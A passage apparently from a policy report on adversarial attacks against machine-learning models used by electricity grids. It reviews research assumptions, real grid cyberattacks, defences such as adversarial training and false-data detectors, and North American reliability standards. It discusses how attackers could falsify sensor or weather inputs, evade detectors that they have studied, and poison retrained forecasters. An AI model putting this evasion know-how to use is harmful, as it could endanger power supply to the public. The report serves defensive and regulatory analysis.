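The test grids are also small or heavily simplified. The largest network in the table has 500 buses, and the Swiss simulation had no network. The Swiss model may understate the danger because it left out the line limits of a real grid. But other simplifications can exaggerate it. In Chu and colleagues' work on false data injection, attacks that overloaded lines under a simplified version of dispatch failed once the simulation included the steps that real control rooms follow.

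Several of the studies use real data for demand, prices or weather. Those on grid events mostly use simulations, which is understandable because large failures are rare and utilities seldom publish the measurements. A classifier trained only on clean simulated events may be easier to mislead than one trained on real disturbances, or it may be less useful even without an attack. *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* recommends that researchers specify their voltage levels, sampling rates, network layouts and fault scenarios, which would at least let a utility judge how closely a test resembles its own system.

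Many of the strongest results assume that the attacker knows the whole model. Of the 34 papers that Sánchez and colleagues surveyed, ten considered only this case, eight considered only an attacker without inside knowledge, six considered only partial knowledge, and the rest compared more than one level of knowledge. Even attackers without inside knowledge often have data good enough to train a substitute model. But in the comparison by Bahwal and colleagues, the same kind of attack did much less damage when the attacker had to guess the type of classifier.

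Outsiders can rarely check the results. Sánchez and colleagues found that only four of the 34 papers provided the code for their attacks, and three of those four were missing files or software components. They ran the fourth and confirmed its results. A regulator who wants to base a pass mark on this research would need some way to repeat it. There are good reasons not to publish working attacks on critical infrastructure, so perhaps a laboratory could hold the code privately and repeat the tests.

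Most of the studies also don't compare attacks with accidental errors of the same size. Heinrich and colleagues include random noise as a baseline, but they measure only its effect on the forecast. A more useful experiment would run the same simulated grid three times: with ordinary forecasts, with random errors added to the inputs, and with input errors chosen by an attacker. If customers lost power only in the third run, the case for a separate adversarial test would be strong. If they also lost power in the second, the operator would need more reserve even if no one attacked the model.

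## How realistic the published attacks are

Most studies of attacks on grid models assume the attacker can already alter the model's input data, and they measure the effects. Public reports of attacks on power companies show what access attackers have had in practice and how they used it.

### Ukraine, 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 people in western Ukraine. According to *10 Years Since the First Ukraine Power Grid Attack*, by the industrial security company Dragos, they got remote access to the dispatchers' SCADA systems and manually opened circuit breakers at 30 substations. The *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) from CyOTE, a US programme on the security of operational technology, puts the number of substations at over 50, across three distribution utilities. The attackers used the same controls as the utilities' staff and did not need to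 cause errors in a forecaster or state estimator.

A second attack, in December 2016, blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. *Ukraine Power Grid Attack (2015)*, a case summary in the online Cyber Escalation Atlas, describes the malware, usually called Industroyer, as "protocol-aware". It could send commands in the formats that substation equipment uses, and so automate what people had done by hand a year earlier. The attackers still caused the outage by operating equipment rather than by misleading anyone about the state of the grid.

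### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snow and low temperatures, attackers hit more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, compares the attacks to arson. At the substations that connect the farms to the grid, the attackers damaged control equipment and deleted system files. The distribution operator lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, though they kept generating electricity. At the heat and power plant, security software blocked a program meant to destroy the plant's data.

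The campaign also hit a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) says the attack shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. The operators reacted quickly, so the outage was short and the heat stayed on.

CERT Polska does not mention a deceived model in its account of either attack. The distribution operator lost data from the farms but did not receive false data. The missing data would still affect a wind forecasting model that relies on recent output. Ordinary faults rarely cut off data from 30 sites in one morning, so a model that works well with a few broken sensors may never have been run with so much data missing. A utility could easily test its model for this by removing the data from a whole group of sites at once.

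### Cases from 2026

The documented case that most resembles the research is a series of attacks in the United States on small industrial computers that run physical equipment. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI, CISA and other agencies, traces the attacks back to at least March and lists local governments, water systems and energy organisations among the victims. The attackers falsified data on operators' displays. They also disabled alarms and shutdown logic, which allowed systems to become unsafe without warning to staff. At one site they left much of the control program intact but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits.

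The agencies don't say whose displays the attackers falsified, but if any belonged to a power company, this was false data injection in the broad sense. It is also unclear whether the false values reached any other software. If the attackers changed only what the screen showed, they would have misled the person looking at it, but a model that takes its data directly from the equipment would still have received the true values. If they changed the values before they left the equipment, both the person and the model would have received false ones.

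The campaign needed preparation more than technical novelty. Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026) attributes it to CyberAv3ngers, a group that US agencies have tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. IntelFusions' summary of that research, *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), says the group spent 18 months building up a fleet of rented servers but needed no custom malware. In late 2023 the group was known for replacing operators' screens with an ideological message, but less than three years later it was hiding the true state of the equipment from its victims.

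In July 2026 a cyber incident in Britain affected what the energy minister Michael Shanks called a "small-scale energy generator". *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026) relays a report in The Telegraph that the plant was offline for four days and that the suspects were Iranian. Officials say the wider grid was never under threat, according to ynet Global's *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days* (2026). Nobody has published how the attackers did it, so the case can't count as evidence for or against attacks on models.

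Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages* that hackers defaced the website of Kyiv's electricity distributor in December 2026. Residents were using the site to cope with long outages caused by Russian strikes on energy infrastructure. An attacker who can cause outages by bombing power stations has little need to fool the operator's load forecaster.

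### What the absence of a known case is worth

None of these reports describes an attacker deceiving a forecasting model, a state estimator or any other grid model. This is fairly good evidence that such attacks do not commonly cause blackouts, because utilities and governments investigate blackouts closely. It is weaker evidence about attacks with smaller effects, because a utility may not investigate a demand forecast that was 3% too low.

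Even conspicuous attacks can take months to become public. CERT Polska investigated the attack on the smaller plant for more than three months and published its findings more than seven months after the attack. Muhammad Yahya Patel of the security company Huntress warns in Muncaster (2026), *Wake-Up Call for CNI After Iranian Attack Shuts Down UK Power Plant*, that some small energy operators may fall below mandatory reporting thresholds. If so, official counts would miss some of the attacks on them.

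According to Buchanan, NERC used "historical precedent" as one factor in scoring how likely each security risk is. The low score for attacks on AI tools therefore partly reflects the lack of known cases, so citing both the score and the lack of cases partly counts the same evidence twice.

### Assumed and documented access

| Access that studies assume | Examples | Closest documented case | What the case leaves open |
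|---|---|---|---|
| Changing grid readings at several sites | Teixeira and colleagues; Bahwal and colleagues | Damaged equipment at more than 30 Polish sites; falsified displays in the US | Whether the attackers could have sent believable false readings from many sites together |
| Having training data or a long record of measurements | Chen and colleagues (2018); Xiao and Weng | Theft of operational information from the large Polish plant | Whether it included anything useful for attacking a model |
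| Submitting inputs to a model and seeing the outputs | *Detect, Repair and Audit* | None of the cases above, though the attackers of 2015 could operate dispatchers' software | Whether intruders would find and use a model |
| Changing weather inputs | Chen and colleagues (2019); Chao and colleagues | None of the cases above | Everything |
| Knowing the whole model | Heinrich and colleagues | None of the cases above | Everything |

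The assumption about grid readings looks more realistic than critics sometimes suggest. In the experiment by Teixeira and colleagues, the attacker needed access to five remote terminal units. The attackers in Poland reached and destroyed similar equipment at more than 30 sites on the same day. However, breaking a device is much easier than making it send plausible false values. The Polish sites also connected wind and solar farms to local networks, so access to five devices there would not necessarily give an attacker the right readings to mislead a transmission operator's estimator.

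Stealing data seems realistic too. Before the attack on the large Polish plant, the intruders spent a long time in its systems and took sensitive operational information. The attacks in several studies require only the training data or a long record of past measurements. Utilities may underrate this risk. In the industry survey that Buchanan presents, stolen information about critical infrastructure ranks 19th of 21 risks, one place below attacks on AI tools.

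The assumption that an attacker knows every detail of a model has much less support, so a regulator should not treat the results of tests that rely on it as a forecast of what the next intruder will do. The documented cases suggest first running cheaper tests that simulate the loss of many sites at once, false values from one site while its alarms are silent, and the loss of trust in a whole data source.

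### Why an attacker might choose a simpler route

An intruder who can open breakers has no obvious reason to attack a forecaster. A breaker opens immediately and the attacker can see that it worked, whereas a false forecast may do nothing because the operator has enough reserve, a later forecast replaces it, or someone corrects it by hand. Chu and colleagues found that false data injection was similarly limited, since even an attacker with complete knowledge could overload a line only if another component also failed.

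Attacking a model also takes an unusual combination of skills. The attacker has to understand machine learning, the particular grid, and how its operators use the model's output. The groups behind the documented attacks clearly had people who understood industrial equipment, and that was enough for their purposes.

This argument is strong for attackers who want a blackout or publicity. It is weaker for attackers who want money, since a trader who profits from slightly wrong prices needs the grid to keep running and the operator to suspect nothing. A government might also prefer a quiet method if it wanted to weaken a rival's grid before a crisis without starting one. The published incidents provide little evidence about either kind of attacker, because both would need to stay out of incident reports to succeed.

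Attackers also tend to lose their access after a direct attack. After the Polish attacks, investigators traced the intruders' route and published recommendations for closing it. A small distortion could persist for much longer. At ERCOT, even errors that nobody was trying to hide could go undetected by the fixed rules for more than six months.

In the American campaign, the attackers altered the equipment's behaviour and also hid the change from the operators, so attackers need not choose between equipment and deception. A learned anomaly detector might have flagged the readings as abnormal, which would give such an attacker a reason to mislead the detector too. Attacks on models seem most likely to occur in real incidents this way, with false data used to hide or prolong a physical attack. If so, testing detectors is more urgent than their modest role in most control rooms suggests.

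### Data from outside the utility

The comparison with breakers doesn't apply to an attacker who has no access to the utility's network. An attacker who altered a weather supplier's forecasts, on computers the utility doesn't control, could change the utility's load forecast but could not open a breaker from there, so the load-forecasting model may be their only way to affect the grid.

One weather supplier may serve many utilities, so the same false temperatures could push several load forecasts in the same direction. Neighbouring grids would then run short at the same time, just when each needed to buy power from the other. Utilities do worry about suppliers, and respondents to the survey that Buchanan presents ranked supply chain attacks first. But they may have been thinking of compromised software and equipment, whereas a weather feed can be false without containing malicious code.

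Weather data are easier to check than many grid readings because several organisations forecast the same weather. A utility can compare its supplier's temperatures with a public forecast every hour at little cost. This would probably reveal a shift of 4°F in every city, the largest in the Swiss study by Chen and colleagues. It would probably miss a shift of 1°F, since forecasts that nobody has tampered with often differ by that much, yet a shift that small moved the Swiss demand forecast by more than 500 MW in some hours. The comparison therefore limits the damage but does not prevent it, and a utility could set its reserve to cover the error from shifts that go undetected. The comparison also fails if both forecasts rely on the same weather model.

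### How AI changes attackers' capacity

AI has made it much faster to find flaws in software. Defenders use it for this too, which helps utilities that can install fixes quickly. Control equipment often gets fixes late, because a utility may have to test the new software and then wait for a planned outage to install it.

In the American campaign, the attackers used the manufacturers' own programming software to connect to exposed and badly configured controllers, so more known flaws would have made little difference. Finding flaws faster matters more at well-defended utilities, where an intruder can't simply connect. These include the large grid operators most likely to use learned models in dispatch.

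AI could help attackers more directly by supplying the machine-learning expertise they lack. Current AI systems are good at ordinary machine-learning work such as training a substitute forecaster on stolen data, so an intruder who understands substations but not neural networks would no longer need to recruit a specialist. None of the incident reports shows this happening, and AI can't give an attacker access to readings that a utility has isolated properly. But a threat model that rules out attacks on learned models because few people have the skills will probably become outdated.

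## How well the defences work

Most published defences for grid models either make the model less sensitive to false inputs or try to detect those inputs before the model uses them. Nearly all of them helped against the attacks tested in their own studies. It is much less clear how much they worsen normal operation when there is no attack, or how well they would work against an attacker who had read the study.

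### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model while training it. Each round starts with a batch of genuine records. The developer searches for the permitted changes that most mislead the current model, then adjusts the model to give better answers on the changed records. The adjusted model has different weaknesses, so the next round needs a new search. In the earlier notation for worst-case error, the developer solves

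$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\;\max_{x' \in A(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y\big)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's settings. The result depends on the set of changes $A(x)$ that the developer chose. A forecaster that has trained against temperature errors of up to 2 °C may still do badly at 4 °C.

Heinrich and colleagues found that adversarial training raised the robustness score of their national wind model from below 0.10 to above 0.46 against every attack they tried. It made little difference to their model for single wind farms, which was already fairly robust. The design of a model and its inputs may therefore matter more than adversarial training.

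*Enabling Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting through Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) explored adversarial training for demand forecasts. Xu and Teng (2023), in *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting*, measured how it affects accuracy on unaltered data. They trained a small neural network on four years of hourly demand in a metropolitan area. Their attacker blocks weather inputs instead of falsifying them, and the software fills each gap with zero or the average value. Adversarial training generally cut the resulting shift in the forecast by more than half, but the average error on unaltered data rose from 6.07% to between 6.88% and 6.95%. For a utility with 10,000 MW of demand, that adds 80 to 90 MW to the average hourly error, even when there is no attack.

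Searching for the worst case also took about 50 milliseconds per record, or roughly half an hour for each pass through the data. Running the searches in parallel cut each pass to 1.7 minutes. At these rates, the searches for the 150 passes that Xu and Teng used would take about four hours in parallel, instead of three days.

Attack detectors can benefit from adversarial training too. In *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) built one that sorts half-second windows of network traffic and electrical measurements into normal operation and five kinds of attack. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of attacks a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are real (1 is perfect). An attacker who adapted to the detector cut its score from 0.96 to 0.67, and adversarial training raised it to 0.82. When the attacker could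 also alter the traffic data, adversarial training raised the score from 0.34 to 0.55.

Those attacks edited the detector's inputs directly and might be impossible on a real grid. Hoque and colleagues therefore ran another test on a simulated 14-bus network, where false readings had to obey a linear model of power flow. The undefended detector found 26% of the false data. Adversarial training raised this to 53%, but the F1 score on ordinary test data fell from 0.89 to 0.84.

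### Certified bounds

To certify a limit on a model's output, a developer can track the range of every intermediate value in the model. Take an invented network that forecasts demand in megawatts from the temperature $t$:

$$f(t) = 9000 + 200\max(0,\,t-20) - 150\max(0,\,t-25)$$

If an attacker can set $t$ anywhere from 24 to 28 °C, then $\max(0,t-20)$ lies between 4 and 8, and $\max(0,t-25)$ lies between 0 and 3. Combining these extremes proves that the forecast stays between 9,350 and 10,600 MW. The true range is only 9,800 to 10,150 MW, because the bounds combine values that no single temperature produces. In a network with many layers, such bounds can become too loose to be useful.

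An exact calculation has to consider which of the $\max$ terms are zero. Xu and Teng's network has 70 of these terms, so there are up to $2^{70}$ combinations, although a good solver can rule out most of them without checking each one. *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control* (2024), which concerns keeping a grid stable after a disturbance, calls the exact method highly time-consuming for larger networks. It also describes a faster kind of "verification" that samples many altered inputs and checks for wrong answers. Sampling can find wrong answers, but a regulator should not treat it as proof that none exist.

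Exact methods are useful even when the proof fails. For the classifiers in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, the calculation either proves that no small change within a range of inputs can flip the answer or produces a counterexample, which the developer can add to the training data.

Randomised smoothing is easier to apply to large models. The software adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the model on each, and takes a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, a small change to the input can't reverse it. Hoque and colleagues tried this on their attack detector and got an F1 score of 0.80 against the adaptive attacker, though this score was measured, not guaranteed. The detector also raised false alarms on 9.1% of normal windows. With half-second windows, that would be about 11 false alarms a minute.

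A certificate covers only the changes it specifies. For the forecaster with 25 weather stations, one might prove that errors of up to 3 °C in five temperatures can't lower the forecast by more than 200 MW. It wouldn't cover an error in a sixth temperature or an error of 4 °C. A certificate also applies only to the model as trained, so it doesn't protect against poisoning and is no longer valid once the utility retrains the model.

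### Bayesian and ensemble forecasts

A Bayesian forecaster combines forecasts from many plausible versions of a model, weighting each version by how well it fits past data. These forecasts tend to diverge when an input is unlike the training data, so an operator can treat a wide spread as a warning. Zhang and colleagues list Bayesian learning among the defences for load forecasting.

A Bayesian forecast warns of a false input when versions of the model disagree, which depends on the input looking unusual. If an attacker replaces tomorrow's temperatures with those of a mild day, the versions will agree on a badly wrong forecast, because each was trained on many mild days. A Bayesian forecast could still help against crude errors and broken sensors, but its uncertainty range does not limit the error an attacker can cause.

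An ensemble combines separate models, usually by averaging or voting, but this alone gives limited protection. The detector that fell from 0.96 to 0.67 was an ensemble of 300 decision trees, all with access to the same data. Complexity doesn't necessarily help either. Zhang and colleagues report a 1–3% drop in performance for an electricity-theft detector that chains several neural networks together.

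Combining forecasts is a better defence when the forecasts use different data and the software doesn't simply average them. Suppose three forecasters with separate weather suppliers predict 10,000, 10,050 and 9,100 MW. The average is about 9,720 MW, but the median is 10,000 MW. If two suppliers are sound, a false feed from the third can't push the median outside the range of the other two forecasts. This requires two more weather contracts and two more models to maintain.

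### Physical laws and independent data

Some combinations of readings can't occur. If three identical lines connect three buses in a triangle, then under the linear model the flow from bus 1 to bus 2 plus the flow from bus 2 to bus 3 must equal the flow from bus 1 to bus 3. Readings of 40, 30 and 70 MW pass this check, while 40, 30 and 90 MW fail it by 20 MW. The check takes very little computation and needs no examples of attacks, but it has to match the grid's current layout, because the relationship no longer holds once a line is opened for maintenance.

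Like the residual test, physical checks miss false readings that are consistent with each other. In Hoque and colleagues' tests on the 14-bus network, a detector that used residuals alone found 99% of crude falsifications but only 7% of consistent ones. It also raised false alarms on about 6% of normal data, so it was hardly better than chance at detecting consistent falsifications.

An independent source of data can help catch attacks that other detectors miss if it contains information about what the attacker changed. Hoque and colleagues also tested detection on recorded traffic in a protocol commonly used between control centres and substations. A detector that read only the message headers caught 87% to 98% of attacks that blocked or replayed messages, but only 11% to 35% of those that altered values. The headers don't contain the values, so a better model of the same data wouldn't help.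 A detector that combined simulated traffic data with the physical residuals caught both message tampering and crude falsification, but only 6% of consistent false data.

For the same reason, comparing two independent weather forecasts protects a load forecaster better than another security monitor on the utility's own network would.

### Learned detectors of false data

*Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is one of two 2026 papers on detecting false data that the ordinary residual test misses. It looks for falsifications small enough to pass as meter noise. In the paper's example, such changes shifted the estimated state by more than 5% while the residuals stayed low. The detector learns from past readings which combinations of measurements normally stay close to constant, as in the triangle of lines, and then measures how far new readings depart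 from them. A key step is rescaling the data in a way that preserves these physical relationships, which standard rescaling would distort.

Li and colleagues tested the method on networks of 14, 30, 57 and 118 buses. It kept working with noise up to about the level they consider typical of phasor measurement units. At much higher noise, an attacker could shift the state of the 14-bus network by 5% without detection. The F1 score on that network fell to just under 0.71 when ten meters, about half the total, were missing. The 118-bus network lost less than 0.2 of its score with up to about 135 meters missing. Results were noisier under the full AC model than under the linear one.

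The paper reports F1 scores but not separate detection and false-alarm rates, and F1 depends on how common attacks are in the test data. The method sets its alarm threshold by splitting the scores from a stretch of data into a low group and a high group. The test of the threshold's stability kept the same proportion of attacked snapshots in every stretch, so it doesn't show how many alarms the method would raise in a week without an attack.

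The noise-signature test by Liu and colleagues, which flags readings that fit together too well, has clearer figures. They simulated normal operation with real demand profiles from ERCOT and set the thresholds from 1,200 normal snapshots. The test detected 89% to 93% of three kinds of learned attack on a 14-bus network and 99% on a 118-bus network, with false alarms on about 4% of normal snapshots. Each check takes less than a microsecond.

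Real meter noise is less regular than the normally distributed noise in the main experiment. When Liu and colleagues used other noise distributions, or correlated the errors of different meters, detection fell to between 70% and 88%. A classifier using 100 labelled examples each of attacked and normal data restored it to about 99%, but raised false alarms on 6% to 10% of normal snapshots. A utility would also need realistic examples of an attack it may never have experienced.

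Hoque and colleagues' detector learns the usual patterns in the grid's estimated states and adds up departures from them over time. Normal states vary in only a few ways because demand at different buses tends to rise and fall together. On a 14-bus network, the detector caught every attack in which the false data changed gradually. On a 118-bus network, it caught only 48% at the slowest rate of change, compared with 14% for an older test that looks for sudden departures from a short-term forecast. The drop on the larger network is a reason not to rely on 14-bus results.

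| Detector | Test data | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise signature (Liu and colleagues) | 14-bus network | 89–93% | 4.0% of snapshots |
| Noise signature, less regular noise (Liu and colleagues) | 14-bus network | 70–88% | 4.3–6.4% of snapshots |
| Noise signature (Liu and colleagues) | 118-bus network | 99% | 4.1% of snapshots |
| Usual patterns (Hoque and colleagues) | 14-bus network | 100% of gradual attacks | 5.3% of sequences |
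| Usual patterns (Hoque and colleagues) | 118-bus network | 48–100% of gradual attacks | 1.1% of 40-step sequences |
| Message headers (Hoque and colleagues) | Recorded traffic | 87–98% (blocked or replayed messages); 11–35% (altered values) | 2.4% of two-minute windows |
| Small falsifications (Li and colleagues) | 14- to 118-bus networks | F1 scores only | Not given |

The false-alarm rates are not comparable, because a detector has one chance to raise a false alarm on a sequence of 40 steps, but 40 chances if it checks each step as a separate snapshot. The 1.1% rate is also very uncertain, since it comes from a single false alarm in 90 sequences.

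### Why tests can flatter a defence

A detector will usually accept some harmful data. An attacker who knows nothing about the detector can get such data past it only by luck, but one who knows how it works can search beforehand for harmful data it will accept. Tests that use a fixed set of attacks do not include this search.

After adversarial training, Hoque and colleagues' detector scored 0.93 against random changes but 0.82 against the attacker who adapted to it. A vendor who reported only the random test would have made the detector look nearly as good under attack as without one.

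A detector may fail even if nobody tailors an attack to it. Liu and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier to recognise the classic form of false data injection, and all three scored at least 0.96. One of them, a neural network, scored zero in all six tests against the newer learned attacks. The noise-signature test could also fail against an attacker who adapts to it.

Li and colleagues argue that, under the linear model, an attacker needs to know the grid more precisely than the defender does, because some of the defender's errors cancel out. That would make evasion harder. But the attack in their experiments was designed to get past older detectors, so their argument still needs to be tested against an attacker trying to evade their own detector.

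The choice of test data can also make results look better than they should. Developers often shuffle their records before splitting them into training and test sets, so nearly identical records from neighbouring moments end up in both. When Hoque and colleagues trained on earlier data and tested on later data, the average F1 score fell from 0.96 to 0.88, and the score for the worst period was 0.77. Xu and Teng split their records at random, so their reported forecasting errors may be too low.

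*Adversarial Machine Learning: A 20-Year Survey of Attacks, Defenses, and Standards* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026) gives much the same advice on testing as Vassilev and colleagues, but also calls for researchers to disclose how much computing power and how many queries the simulated attacker had. Without those figures, a utility can't tell whether a defence held because it was strong or because the simulated attack was weak.

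### What an alarm is worth

Even a very accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a detector checks one snapshot a minute for a year, or 525,600 snapshots. It detects 99% of attacked snapshots and raises false alarms on 0.1% of normal ones. One attack occurs that year and lasts for 60 snapshots. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{60 \times 0.99}{60 \times 0.99 + 525{,}540 \times 0.001} = \frac{59.4}{584.9} \approx 0.10$$

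The detector raises about 59 true alarms and 526 false ones, so only about one alarm in ten is real. If an attack came only once in ten years, about one alarm in ninety over the decade would be real.

Counting individual alarms makes the detector look worse than it is, because the 59 true alarms arrive within an hour while the false ones average fewer than one and a half a day. The software could wait for two alarms in a row before alerting staff. If false alarms are independent, the probability of a false pair at any given minute is 0.001 × 0.001, or about one every two years. The year's one attack would almost certainly produce a pair within its first few minutes.

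In practice, though, false alarms come in clusters. A stuck sensor, an outdated network model or an unusual storm can set off a detector for hours. If ten such events occur in a year, grouping the alarms reduces hundreds of them to about a dozen incidents, and only about one in eleven of those is an attack. Reviewers have much less work, but the proportion of real attacks barely changes.

Missed attacks cluster too. A detection rate of 99% could mean that the detector misses one snapshot in every hundred during any attack, or that it misses one attack in every hundred entirely. Grouping solves only the first problem. It also delays the alert and can make the detector miss a very brief attack.

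The published detectors are further from practical use than their detection rates suggest. At 4% false alarms and one snapshot a minute, the noise-signature test would raise about 21,000 false alarms a year, or 58 a day. Requiring four consecutive detections before raising an alarm would cut this to one or two a year if the false detections were independent. A utility could also tighten the thresholds, but it would need far more than 1,200 normal snapshots, because at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% a sample that small contains only about one false alarm, too few to set a threshold reliably.

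### What is ready for a test

Loss of inputs is the easiest place to start testing. Xu and Teng's forecaster had six weather inputs that an attacker could block, so a tester could try all 64 combinations for each hour of a test year. Physical checks and comparisons between data sources can also be tested now, because a tester can introduce an error of known size and see whether the software flags it. The requirement should also limit false alarms during normal operation and planned maintenance.

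Developers understand adversarial training well enough to use it now, but a contract should specify the error allowed under attack and the accuracy required on clean data, and leave the training method to the vendor. For linear regressions and small neural networks, the vendor can often calculate the worst-case error exactly. For larger models, the realistic option is for a tester who knows the defence to search for successful attacks, and certified bounds are still mostly research. Bayesian forecasting may be useful for ordinary uncertainty, but its use as a defence against attackers is also still mostly research.

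Learned detectors of false data are not yet ready to serve as the evidence that a model is safe to use. A utility could test one by running it in the background for a year on the utility's own measurements, in time order, and counting the incidents it would have reported to staff. The noise-signature test is a good candidate because it takes few resources to run. Until such trials have been done, having a detector is a poor reason to give a forecasting model more authority.

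## What North American reliability standards require

No North American reliability standard requires a utility to test a learned model against deliberately false inputs. The standards mostly protect the computers and networks around a model. The level of protection depends on where the model runs and how quickly its mistakes could affect the grid. Tom Alrich, who has written about the CIP standards for more than a decade, notes in Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?* that almost all of them predate generative AI's rise to importance and "say nothing at all either for or against it".

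### How a standard becomes binding

Under section 215 of the Federal Power Act, FERC can certify an organisation to write mandatory reliability standards, and it certified NERC in 2006. A standard starts as a request that describes what the standard should achieve. A drafting team of mostly utility staff writes the text, and the industry votes on it. NERC's board then adopts the standard and NERC files it with FERC, which can approve it or send it back. FERC can also order NERC to address a particular problem, but NERC writes the text.

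Either body can enforce a standard once it takes effect. According to FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026), auditors rely on a company's own documents to decide whether it has complied. A robustness requirement would therefore have to make companies keep records that an auditor who knows little about machine learning could check.

The standards process is slow. The main controls in CIP-003-11 come from recommendations that a NERC review team published in October 2022. NERC filed the standard in December 2024, and FERC approved it on 19 March 2026. ReliabilityFirst, one of the six regional organisations that monitor compliance, says in its *CMEP July 2026 Update Letter* (2026) that companies must comply from 1 July 2029, almost seven years after the recommendations. A robustness requirement that started now and took as long would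 become binding in 2033. Any list of known attacks in it would be badly out of date by then, which is a good reason for a standard to set a maximum acceptable error and let the tester choose the attacks.

FERC also estimates the cost of each standard. It expects 1,673 US organisations to spend a combined 258,000 hours or so on paperwork for CIP-003-11 over three years, at a cost of $25 million. It estimates a total cost of about $34,000 for each of the 406 small organisations, which it does not consider significant. Testing one complicated model could easily cost more than that, but a requirement limited to models that feed dispatch or operate equipment would apply to far fewer organisations.

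### Which models the rules cover

Suppose a large regional grid operator runs a five-minute load forecaster in its main control centre. Dispatch software uses each forecast automatically, an outside supplier provides the weather data, and staff retrain the model every month. Elsewhere, a utility has installed a learned voltage controller at a small transmission substation. The controller reads the local voltage and keeps it within limits by adjusting a transformer, without human approval for each adjustment.

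CIP-002 requires each company to identify its BES Cyber Systems and rate them low, medium or high impact. A computer generally counts only if its failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. A false five-minute forecast can change power plants' output in the next dispatch run, so the system that produces it probably counts. In such a control centre, it would be rated high impact. A day-ahead forecasting system probably would not count, even though a forecast far too low could leave the grid short of power the next afternoon.

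The operator cannot avoid the rating by having a backup forecaster, because the definition does not take redundancy into account. This makes sense for attacks, since the backup may use the same false temperatures.

Alrich argues that a language model that only advises a person falls outside the CIP standards, because it has no effect on the grid within 15 minutes. This is probably right for a chatbot that searches manuals, but it is less convincing for an assistant that recommends actions in an emergency, since an operator might follow its advice within two minutes. Utilities protect the systems that produce control-room alarms, even though alarms also only inform people. A model outside the definition may still get many of the same protections if it shares a protected network with a BES Cyber System.

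The voltage controller acts immediately, so it meets the 15-minute test. But its rating depends on the substation, and a small substation is usually low impact. The controller would therefore come under far fewer rules than the forecaster, although it operates equipment directly. If the utility moved the controller to a major substation, its rating would rise to medium without any change in the model.

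FERC (2026) approved a new version, CIP-002-8, on 19 March, and companies must comply from 1 July 2028. It clarifies that a company that owns transmission lines has a control centre if it can operate equipment at two or more locations through SCADA. It also assigns points to each line such a centre controls, with more for higher voltages. A total of 6,000 points generally separates medium impact from low, although some local systems that mainly serve their own customers are exempt. NERC chose this threshold after a field test with 22 companies. The points measure how much of the grid an intruder could disrupt, which is a reasonable basis for cybersecurity rules. They do not reflect how much control the software has over equipment, so two control centres with identical lines get the same score even if only one lets a model switch equipment by itself.

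### Access and network controls

At the forecaster's control centre, CIP-004 requires background checks and training for staff with access. CIP-005 requires a protected network boundary and multi-factor authentication for remote access, and CIP-007 covers security patches, malicious software and user accounts. These rules make it much harder for an outsider to reach the forecaster or the training data stored with it.

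The standards probably give less protection to copies of historical demand and weather records held elsewhere. CIP-011 covers information that someone could use to break into a BES Cyber System or threaten its security, such as details of its network. Demand and weather records describe the grid rather than its computers, so they may well fall outside CIP-011. But an attacker with these records could train a substitute for the forecaster and use it to prepare an attack, as Chen and colleagues did in their experiments.

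Alrich reports that some people in the industry want to extend CIP-004 so that an AI agent could have the same access as a vetted employee. He objects that nobody can fully audit a large language model or permanently fix its faults, and that the grid needs "100% certainty". Certainty is too much to ask, because operators and relays also make mistakes, and the grid carries reserves partly for that reason. His objection to comparing AI agents with employees is stronger. A background check is evidence of how a person is likely to behave, but it has no obvious equivalent for a model that could be misled by the next document it reads. A robustness test would be closer to what is needed than an adapted background check.

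Most of these rules do not apply to the low-impact voltage controller, which falls mainly under CIP-003. From July 2029, CIP-003-11 will require the utility to authenticate remote users, protect their passwords and other credentials in transit, and detect malicious traffic to or from low-impact sites that outsiders could reach over a network. Currently, the utility only has to look for malicious traffic in vendor connections.

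Two members of the public told FERC that these controls were not enough. One, Tammer Haddad, called the standard a "detection-only approach" and wanted it to require a response too. FERC acknowledged that CIP-003-11 has no explicit requirement to respond or repair the damage unless an incident disrupts a system, but it approved the standard, noting that companies must have incident response plans. For the voltage controller, the utility would have to watch for a suspicious connection but would have no fixed deadline for cutting it off. Because the controller adjusts a transformer every few minutes, it could make many harmful changes in a day.

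### Changes to a model

CIP-010 covers changes to medium- and high-impact systems. The current version requires companies to keep a record of each system's software, patches and open network ports, authorise changes to them, and check that the changes have not weakened security controls. For high-impact systems, companies must normally try changes in a test environment first.

It is unclear whether the forecaster's monthly retraining counts as a change under CIP-010. Retraining alters the numbers in the model file but not the program. A company could reasonably call that file software, because it determines the forecast, or data, because the program reads it. If it is data, the company could retrain the model without a CIP-010 review.

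A review could reveal that someone had replaced the model file, if the company included that file in its records. But the review checks whether access restrictions and other security controls still work, and training a model on poisoned data would not affect those. The retrained forecaster could pass every check and still underpredict demand by 5% on hot days.

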